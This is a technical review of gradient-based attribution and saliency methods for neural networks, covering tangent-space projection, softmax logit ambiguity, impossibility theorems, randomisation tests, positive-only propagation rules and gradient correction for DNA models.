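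Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent space with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The derivative of the rebuilt image with respect to the code shows how the image changes as the code changes, and they used the directions of strongest change as the tangent space. The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and they expected it to be difficult and computationally demanding for larger collections such as ImageNet.

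After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked similar again, and they were less noisy than the raw maps. Anders and colleagues also trained networks to change the projected maps directly. The projected maps changed much less than the raw maps had, even when the training gave the target picture more than twice as much weight.

The exact guarantee does not cover integrated gradients, because points on the integration path may lie off the manifold, where two models that agree on the data can have completely different gradients. Anders and colleagues used the input's tangent space at every point on the path, which made the maps more stable in practice.

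Flow models, which turn noise into an image step by step, offer another way to remove off-manifold directions. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) considers the case where every finished image lies on the manifold. A small change to an unfinished image can then only move the finished one along the manifold, so passing a gradient backwards through the model removes any part that points off the manifold. Real images lie only approximately on a manifold, so for them this part should shrink rather than disappear. The method is meant for steering image generation, and the backward pass also stretches and rotates the rest of the gradient, so the result can't be used directly as an attribution.

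### Adding the same function to every logit

Gradients of classifiers have a further ambiguity that does not depend on a data manifold. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

where C is the number of classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function h(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(h(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every possible input, on or off the manifold. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇h, which can be anything. This matters because attribution methods usually differentiate a logit.

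For example, a classifier with a single input x might have logits 2x for "cat" and −x for "dog", so the gradient of the cat logit is +2. Adding −5x to both logits gives −3x and −6x, which changes that gradient to −3. The probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3x in both versions, so raising x makes "cat" more likely in both. Someone reading the sign of the cat logit's gradient would wrongly conclude that raising x makes "cat" less likely in the second version.

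Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They added to every logit the same multiple of the network's activity in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer. They made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer to locate an object. The maps from the altered logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, because the term has no effect on the loss (the error that training reduces). They illustrate the effect with a few images, which is enough to show that it is possible.

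The usual reply is to differentiate something that the added function does not affect. The probability is one option, and the difference between two logits is another. The gradient of the standard classification loss for class i is

∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + p₁∇f₁ + … + p_C∇f_C

Adding h to every logit contributes −∇h to the first term and +∇h to the rest, since the probabilities add up to 1.

This solves the softmax problem, but similar losses still do not guarantee similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its derivative by as much as εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the derivative can change by up to 10, enough to reverse most signs. The wave can also run along the data manifold, so tangent projection does not guarantee similar gradients when two models agree only approximately.

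Confident predictions also shrink the gradient of the probability. For two classes, the gradient of the probability p₁ is p₁(1 − p₁) times the gradient of the logit difference, and at p₁ = 0.9999 that factor is about 0.0001. The sign is still correct in principle, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily dominate the gradient of the loss for confident examples.

Differentiating probabilities and projecting onto the tangent space solve different problems:

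| Change to the model | Logit gradient | Projected logit gradient | Probability gradient | Projected probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the logits only off the manifold | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| Add one function to every logit | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |

### What ordinary training does

All these results show that a network with misleading gradients can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Anders and colleagues had to train for the number 42, and Lerma and Lucas added their extra term by hand.

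Training a linear model on the toy data shows what may happen without such interference. The model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is squared error. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is 2 × (prediction − target) × x₂, which is always zero because x₂ is zero in every example. Training therefore finds w₁ = 1 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value, perhaps 0.03 or −0.03. The model is unlikely to end up with a weight of −10, but the second attribution is equally likely to be positive or negative. A raw gradient map would show x₂ faintly, while a map of gradient signs would show it as strongly as x₁.

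Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. In this example, it would pull w₂ towards zero but would not change its sign.

Something similar happens inside a deep network. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) explains that each update to a layer's weights is proportional to the activations entering that layer. Training therefore changes the weights only within the span of those activations (the directions that can be made by adding and scaling them). Outside that span, the weights keep their random starting values. As training proceeds, the network's derivatives align more closely with the main directions in which its activations vary.

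However, the span of the data can be much larger than the tangent space at any one point. For example, a circle has only one tangent direction at each point, but its points span the whole plane, so training on them affects weights in both dimensions. The part of the gradient that points off the manifold at one input may therefore still reflect what the network learned from other inputs.

Bordt and colleagues generated their small digit images with a decoder, so they knew the manifold exactly. The tangent share is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the tangent space. It averaged 0.31 for a classifier with over 99% test accuracy, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. At 0.31, the part of the gradient pointing off the manifold is about three times as long as the part along it.

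The share started at the random level, rose quickly early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. More training can therefore make the gradient less aligned. The share also fell when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the images to 256 by 256 pixels without changing the set of digits.

Bordt and colleagues also looked at the tangent and off-manifold parts separately. The tangent part often made sense. For a handwritten 3, for example, it was negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8. The off-manifold part was a scatter of positive and negative spots with no obvious pattern. In a user study, people who did not know that the pictures were explanations usually judged the map with the larger tangent share to be more structured. But a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, and it has nothing to do with the model. The paper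 therefore treats alignment with the manifold as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

None of these results measures how often the signs are wrong. One could estimate how often they are arbitrary by training the same network from many random starting points and counting how often the signs differ between the trained networks. Finding out how often they mislead would require comparing them with the effects of actual changes to the input.

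Bordt and colleagues also proved that good test accuracy does not guarantee alignment. They constructed a curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate, x₁, for half its length and at right angles to it for the other half. The class depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The classifier with the widest margin between the classes makes no errors, and its gradient always points along x₁. The gradient therefore lies in the curve's tangent space for about half the examples and at right angles to it for the rest. A small network trained on this task behaved the same way, though no one had tried to manipulate it.

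The raw gradient is correct in this example, although Bordt and colleagues present it as a failure of alignment. The classifier uses only x₁, and raising x₁ favours the positive class. Where the data manifold runs at right angles to x₁, tangent projection would return zero and remove x₁ from the attribution. Projection depends only on how the data vary near a single input, so it cannot detect a feature that is constant there but differs between the classes.

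Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why logit gradients look meaningful when they could be arbitrary. If exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to how likely image x is within class i, the gradient of the logit points towards more typical images of that class, whether or not moving in that direction helps to distinguish it from other classes. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implied likelihoods matched the data better or worse than usual.

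To check the match, they started from random inputs, followed each network's gradients to create images of a given class, and used a separate classifier to identify them. The classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of images from the standard network, 73% from the network trained to match the data and 16% from the network trained to match the data poorly. A simpler method, which penalises large gradients, reached 80%.

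The networks with the better matches also had clearer gradient maps, which were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy. More surprisingly, these maps identified the pixels unimportant to the standard network better than its own gradients did. This suggests that a good score on such a test can reflect what the images look like as well as how the model works. Accuracy fell, however, from 78.0% for the standard network to 72.2% for the one trained to match the data and 76.6% for the one with the gradient penalty.

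### Robust training

Adversarial training also brings gradients closer to the manifold. It replaces training images with slightly altered versions chosen to increase the classifier's error, so the network learns to resist such changes. On the generated digits, Bordt and colleagues found that it raised the tangent share from 0.31 to 0.68. Even then, the off-manifold part of the gradient is about as long as the tangent part.

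Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect alignment to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output changes little when noise moves the input off the manifold. For small random noise u with variance σ² in each direction, the change in output is approximately ∇f · u, and its average square is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is restricted to off-manifold directions, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts. Therefore, as the noise becomes very small,

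(average squared change from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = (squared length of the off-manifold part) / (squared length of the gradient)

A low ratio means both that the model is robust off the manifold and that its gradient lies along the manifold. The ratio is 1 − 0.31², or about 0.90, for a gradient with a tangent share of 0.31, and about 0.54 for one with a share of 0.68. The equation shows that alignment and off-manifold robustness are the same property for small changes. It does not explain why robust training should produce that property.

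Their explanation starts from a training objective that adds a penalty on the gradient's squared length to the usual loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the penalty splits into a separate term for each. Shrinking the part along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the penalty on it conflicts with accuracy, but the off-manifold part can shrink without raising the usual loss on the training data. In the toy example, the penalty would push the derivative for x₂ from −10 towards 0, while fitting the data would keep the derivative for x₁ near 1.

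Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They trained the networks with several robustness methods at different strengths, using 10 random seeds. With little or no robust training, off-manifold noise changed the outputs more than noise of the same size along the manifold. As the strength increased, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the response along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

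The result for standard networks is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Bordt and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 images in their user study, the tangent share of the raw gradient was about 0.27, compared with roughly 0.2 for a random direction. This implies that the network responds more strongly to changes along the manifold than off it, at least when the changes are tiny. Differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Bordt and colleagues differentiated logits and trained on images rebuilt by an autoencoder, which places the data on the estimated manifold. Srinivas and colleagues used the original photographs and measured how the outputs responded to noise of finite size.

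Srinivas and colleagues also used an image generator to estimate how to make a picture more typical, and compared these estimates with the networks' gradients. The two looked most alike at intermediate strengths of robust training, where the networks were accurate and robust off the manifold. This is only indirect evidence that the gradients are right, because the estimates were a substitute for the gradients of an ideal classifier, which nobody can compute for real photographs.

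Their theory suggests that an ideal classifier's gradient would be confined to the parts of an image that carry information about the class. To test this, they placed an irrelevant letter A above or below a handwritten digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

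Later work uses robust gradients for other purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, and cites the softmax argument as a reason not to rely on a standard one. But adversarial training only partly answers that argument. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the loss unchanged on both altered and ordinary images, so adversarial training cannot rule out such a function. It protects only the gradients of the loss or the probabilities.

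*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes evidence that aligned gradients make it easier to reconstruct private training data from a model.

### When the off-manifold part is useful

Robust training and tangent projection both reduce the off-manifold part of the gradient, but in language models this part can carry useful information. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) studies the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. The J-lens uses the derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to those of an earlier layer, averaged over many inputs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the off-manifold part of this average can take any value without affecting the model's outputs on the data. It also shows in a small demonstration that fine-tuning can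 change what the J-lens displays while barely affecting the outputs.

In Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the tool worked much worse when Mackey and colleagues kept only the tangent part, which they had expected to carry most of the information. Much of the tool's explanatory power came from the off-manifold part. They suggest that training shapes this part even though the data do not determine it, perhaps because training tends to produce simple functions.

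Averaging explains some of the loss. In the middle and later layers, the tangent parts for different inputs point in different directions and largely cancel out. An attribution for a single input isn't averaged this way, so projection may damage it less. It also matters how well the tangent space is defined. Robinson and colleagues found that token embeddings do not form a smooth manifold, so the tangent space is less clearly defined for language models than for images.

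## Proofs about signs, squares and rectified gradients

A method can lose information about direction when it averages a gradient, squares it or discards its negative values, even if the gradient is correct. Proofs show what each operation loses, although some cover less than their papers suggest.

### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can tell a user how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to some amount δ. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the attributions φ for an input x always add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output on the baseline:

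φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline can be a single input or a whole distribution, such as the training data. A method is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that the feature's own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

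The problem appears even in a model with one feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(b) for a baseline b. Let x = 1 and b = 0. Model A computes f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 1 at x = 1. Both models give the feature an attribution of 1, but increasing x slightly raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B.

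Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the models can be flexible enough, then for any behaviour within δ of the input and any attribution value, some model has both. They fix the function near the input and change it further away until its average on the baseline gives the desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can depend on just one of them.

The theorem puts this in terms of a test. Suppose a user looks at the attributions and then accepts or rejects the hypothesis that increasing a feature raises the output. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the hypothesis among all models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. Models A and B have the same attribution, so the user rejects the hypothesis with the same probability p for both. The user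 is therefore right about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p, which gives

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The same argument applies when a user wants to know whether a feature matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took SHAP-style scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

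The attribution of 1 is still a correct contribution for both models, but it does not predict what a small change will do.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, or to a baseline within δ of the input. It also does not apply to the raw gradient, which is not complete and correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. Gradient times input is not complete for general models either. Most importantly, the theorem describes the worst case over a family of models, and training might favour models for which attributions are more informative.

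Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case, using the models axⁿ − x at x = 1 with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the derivative have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. For n = 2 and a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the derivative is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. But the result depends on the baseline more than their statement suggests. A single baseline point at 0.8 also meets their stated condition, and with that baseline the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

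They also tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. To find the true direction, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and compared the average outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular datasets, the raw gradient did much better, as did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. The theorem does not cover the raw gradient, so it can't explain why the raw gradient also did poorly on images.

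### Evaluating the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help a loan application can try several higher and lower incomes and compare the results.

They prove a guarantee for the question of whether a feature affects the output at all within a range of width δ. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and somewhere in the range it departs from zero by at least ε. The departure cannot be a narrow spike, because its sides have a slope of at most L. Away from the ends of the range, it must be at least 2ε/L wide. A randomly chosen value therefore lands on it with probability at least 2ε/(Lδ), and n random values find it with probability at least

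1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries give a 92% chance of finding the effect. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of finding an effect takes about 20,000 evaluations.

Repeated evaluation measures finite effects directly, so it needs no assumption about how far the gradient can be trusted. However, changing one feature on its own can still move the input away from the training data.

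### Wrong signs for hidden units

Methods that are not complete can make a different mistake by giving even a contribution the wrong sign. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) studies this for hidden units, where gradient times activation is a common measure of importance.

Suppose a hidden unit has activation y and the rest of the network computes max(y − 1, 0). At y = 1.1 the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, or eleven times the whole output. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that examples like this can be extended to give the wrong sign. One way is to subtract 0.5y, so that the network computes

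max(y − 1, 0) − 0.5y

At y = 1.1 the gradient is +0.5, and gradient times activation is +0.55. But the output is −0.45, compared with 0 when the unit is off, so the unit's contribution is negative. The quadratic toy function at the start of the report had the same problem because of its curvature, and here a single ReLU is enough to cause it.

Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which another measure, internal influence, has the opposite sign to a unit's contribution. Internal influence averages the output's gradient with respect to the unit along the path from baseline to input. Suppose the unit computes y = −x and the output equals y. Internal influence gives the unit a score of +1, which is the correct local direction because raising y would raise the output. But raising x from 0 to 1 lowers y from 0 to −1, and the output falls with it, so the unit's contribution is −1.

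Their own measure, *conductance*, follows the unit as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. It multiplies each small change in the unit's activation by the gradient with respect to that activation and adds up the products. In the ReLU example, the gradient is −0.5 until y reaches 1 and +0.5 for the last 0.1, so the total is −0.5 + 0.05 = −0.45, which is correct. Conductance is complete within each layer, so its scores are contributions and can still be wrong about the effect of a small change.

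Dhamdhere and colleagues report that wrong signs also occur in real networks, such as one that classifies reviews as positive or negative. But gradient times activation did well when they switched off filters (groups of related units) one at a time in an Inception image classifier. Across 100 images, its correlation with the resulting drop in score was 0.92, compared with 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation, because switching off one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. This objection is fair if the aim is to divide credit among filters, but not if it is to predict the effect of switching off a filter.

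### Noise and frequency

The sign of an averaged gradient can depend on how much noise the method adds. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* explains this by breaking the model's output into waves of different frequencies. Frequency here means how rapidly the output rises and falls as one pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.

Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, so small, rapid wiggles can dominate the gradient, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's example of a tiny wave added to the loss. Adding noise has the opposite effect, because the rises and falls of a rapid wave cancel when they are averaged. For the wave sin(ωx) and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average gradient is

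ω × exp(−σ²ω²/2) × cos(ωx)

The factor ω favours high frequencies and the exponential suppresses them, so together they favour a middle band. More noise moves this band towards lower frequencies.

The function f(x) = sin(x) − 0.1 sin(20x) combines a slow wave with a small, fast one. At x = 0, the slow wave has a gradient of +1 and the fast wave has a gradient of −2, for a total of −1. When noise is added to x, the average gradient is −0.21 for σ = 0.05 and +0.72 for σ = 0.1. Both signs can be useful, because raising x by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.01, while raising it by 0.3 raises the output by about 0.32. The noise level therefore determines the size of change that the explanation describes.

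The paper proves a similar sign change for the averaged gradient in integrated gradients, with path length in place of noise level. It concludes that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution. The proof omits the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. For a model with one feature, including that multiplication and using the full path gives the correct contribution, because integrated gradients is complete.

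### Squared gradients

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* favors squaring the gradients before averaging them so that they cannot cancel, but squaring also discards their direction. If the output is x² and the input is 0, the average squared gradient is 4σ². This shows that the feature matters, but not that any change to it would raise the output, because the average is the same for −x², where any change would lower the output.

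The paper also derives a formula in which noise suppresses high frequencies in squared gradients, as it does in ordinary ones, but the formula fails for a simple wave. The squared gradient of sin(ωx) is ω² cos²(ωx), which is never negative, so averaging cannot cancel it. As the noise increases, the average approaches ω²/2 instead of zero. In the two-wave example, noise of σ = 0.1 raises the average squared gradient from 1 to about 2.4, most of which comes from the fast wave. Squaring therefore keeps real effects from cancelling, along with the rapid wiggles that the noise was supposed to remove.

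In practice, squares did better in the paper's pixel-removal tests. These tests delete pixels one at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and record how far the classifier's confidence falls. A lower score is better. On ImageNet, squaring made a statistically significant difference to all three methods:

| Method | Deletion score, ordinary gradients | Deletion score, squared gradients |
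|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients without the final multiplication | 0.182 | 0.168 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.204 | 0.187 |

The paper also proposes choosing the noise level separately for each image, but on this test doing so raised squared SmoothGrad's score from 0.157 to 0.187.

The deletion test provides little information about signs. A signed ranking puts pixels with large positive gradients at one end and pixels with large negative gradients at the other, although deleting either kind can lower the confidence. Squaring the gradients puts both kinds at the top, so it can improve the order of deletion while removing all information about which pixels raise the output.

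### Filtering the gradient across the image

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, remove a different kind of high frequency, fine detail across the picture, much of which they trace to max-pooling. This step keeps only the largest value in each small block of activations. On the backward pass, the position that held the largest value receives all the gradient, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The pattern also appears in untrained networks. Average-pooling, which shares the gradient among all positions, reduces it.

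Their method, FORGrad, removes spatial frequencies above a cut-off. They choose the cut-off for each network and attribution method to maximise *faithfulness*, a score based on adding and deleting pixels, and then measure the score on different images. Higher is better:

| Method (ResNet50) | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
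| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Filtering brought SmoothGrad up to the level of its squared version, which gained nothing from the filter. A signed method can therefore match a squared one on this kind of test without discarding the sign. But for most methods, filtering hardly changed the scores on a second measure, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random groups of pixels. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to that measure's bias towards fine detail.

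They also found that the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original. This supports their view that the discarded detail is mostly noise, at least for the changes they tried, but it does not show that the sign for each pixel is more accurate. Filtering blends a pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours, so a negative gradient can become positive if the gradients around it are positive.

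### Randomisation tests

A cleaner map may depend more on the image than on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checking whether its maps change. A second test compares the maps of a normal network with those of one that has memorised randomly shuffled labels.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed, even though the randomised network's predictions were meaningless. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. With their own code, they still found that randomising the last layer left the maps unchanged.

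With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution remained similar. But when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had made this point in reply to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They examined integrated gradients on handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and integrated gradients assigns every black pixel exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two unrelated lists of random positive numbers have a rank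 correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries in each is set to zero.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4. This still overstates the similarity, because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the pixel values, which are the same for both networks. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random lists gave a correlation of 0.42. With the signs kept, the correlation was zero, and parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights became random.

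Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that the signs of integrated gradients depend on the network's weights, and that a picture of absolute values can hide that dependence. They did not claim that this makes the method trustworthy. A user who sees only the absolute values still has reason to worry, because a trained network and a random one can produce similar pictures.

Passing the randomisation test does not show that the signs are right, because a method that reversed the sign of every gradient would produce maps that respond to randomisation exactly as strongly as the correct ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reviews work reporting that the outcome can also depend on the task, on how the maps are processed and on noise.

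### Why positive-only methods ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues explain mathematically why many methods that pass back only positive values fail the randomisation test. Their proof concerns a version of LRP called the z⁺-rule. The basic rule shares out relevance in proportion to zᵢwᵢⱼ, which can be negative. The z⁺-rule keeps only the positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [max(zᵢwᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(zₖwₖⱼ, 0)] Rⱼ

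Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Such multiplications act like repeated mixing. Suppose a layer turns the relevance (a, b) of two units into

(0.7a + 0.4b, 0.3a + 0.6b)

and that an explanation of "cat" starts with (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" with (0, 1). After one layer, they become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After five such layers, they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), which would look identical on a map.

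Sixt and colleagues prove that this also happens when the matrices differ from layer to layer, provided they converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The product then approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector to the same line. The upper layers, which separate the classes, can change only the scale of the map or reverse all its signs at once. In the experiments, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed a whole map. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each unit is connected only to a small patch of the image.

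Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks by passing pairs of random relevance vectors from a late layer down to the input. For nearly all the modified methods they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The basic LRP rule did not converge because it is equivalent to gradient times input and its matrices contain negative entries.

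DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline instead of derivatives, also avoided the problem. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights let each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or Rectified Gradients. What they block depends on the gradient arriving from above, so a layer does not act as a fixed matrix. Experiments show a similar loss of information in these methods, however. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, compared maps for the classes that VGG-16 considered most and least likely. A correlation near 1 means that the map is almost the same whichever class it is supposed to explain:

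| Method | Without negative values | With negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, final layer | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation (the version with negatives is the raw gradient) | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Rectified Gradients | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Taking absolute values too early causes the problem in Grad-CAM. The method gives each channel (a map of where one visual feature occurs) a weight equal to the channel's average gradient, adds up the weighted channels and only then sets negative totals to zero. Suppose a channel that responds to dogs' ears has a weight of +2 for "dog" and −2 for "cat". Ordinary Grad-CAM uses the ears as evidence for the dog and against the cat. The modified version by Khakzar and colleagues takes absolute values before adding, so the ears count equally as evidence for both.

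They also used photographs containing several kinds of object and checked whether the brightest point of each map fell on the right one. Ordinary Grad-CAM succeeded 74.1% of the time with a separate map for each class, and 48.9% of the time when the map for the top class was used for every class. With absolute values, the figures were 60.4% and 58.1%, so separate maps hardly helped.

Negative values do not solve everything. Khakzar and colleagues noticed that raw gradient maps for different classes still looked alike in many images.

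### Alignment with the input

Zheng and colleagues explain LRP, guided backpropagation and Rectified Gradients in the same way, by arguing that all three tend to reproduce the input. A ReLU unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input. A sum of active weight vectors with positive multipliers therefore tends to point towards the input, while negative multipliers reverse some of the vectors and make the sum resemble the input less.

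For example, let the input be (1, 0) and let three active units have weight vectors (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the gradients arriving at these units are 1, 1 and −1, the input gradient is (1, 1.42), which points well away from the input. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0 and returns (1.71, 0.71), which is much closer to the input's direction.

Zheng and colleagues prove that for a network with one large hidden layer and random weights that are equally likely to point in any direction, the resulting scores are approximately proportional to the input. Each score then has the same sign as the stored pixel value. If the images are centred on the average colour, pixels brighter than average will score positive and darker ones negative, regardless of their effect on the output.

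For deeper networks, they prove that closer alignment at one layer improves alignment at the layer below, assuming that the units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long. Random networks nearly satisfy this assumption, but trained ones are further from it. In VGG-16, the trained network's maps resembled the input less than the random network's did. The trained network's maps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. These maps therefore contain some information about what the network has learned, but their resemblance to the image is not evidence of that.

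Zheng and colleagues argue that their theory fits the evidence better than the convergence argument does. They say convergence implies that no change to the upper layers should affect the map, while their theory implies that randomising weights should change it little and deleting most of them should change it a lot. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, the maps lost much of their content. However, the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes matrices with zero columns, which deleting weights can produce, so this result is weaker evidence against them than it appears. The two explanations are also compatible for the z⁺-rule, since relevance could converge to a single direction that happens to resemble the input.

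## Experiments where the right attribution is known

Proofs about specially constructed functions do not show how well attributions work on ordinary trained networks. Researchers can test this by training a network on data whose causes they chose themselves. For example, they might plant patterns in random DNA sequences or hide a mark in photographs, then check whether an attribution identifies what they added.

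### Centring the gradients of DNA models

A DNA sequence is a string of the bases A, C, G and T. Networks usually receive each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others, so C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to 1, so they lie on a flat surface called a simplex. Raising all four at once moves the input off this surface, to a point that matches no DNA sequence.

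Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, applied tangent projection to this surface. The direction that leaves the simplex is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the unsupported part of the gradient is whatever the four entries have in common. Removing it means subtracting their mean:

corrected gᵢ = gᵢ − (g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T) / 4

Suppose the gradients for (A, C, G, T) at one position are (5, 4, 6, 5) and the base present is C. Gradient times input gives the position a score of +4. Subtracting the mean of 5 from each gradient gives (0, −1, 1, 0), so the score for C becomes −1.

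The negative sign is the useful one because C can only be removed by putting another base in its place. To first order, replacing C with G changes the output by 6 − 4 = +2, and replacing it with A or T changes it by +1. Every replacement raises the output, so C lowers it relative to the other bases. These estimates are the same before and after the correction because the common part cancels in the subtraction. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, from 2023, estimates the effects of mutations from such differences, so it doesn't need to subtract the mean. The correction matters when the gradient of the present base is shown by itself.

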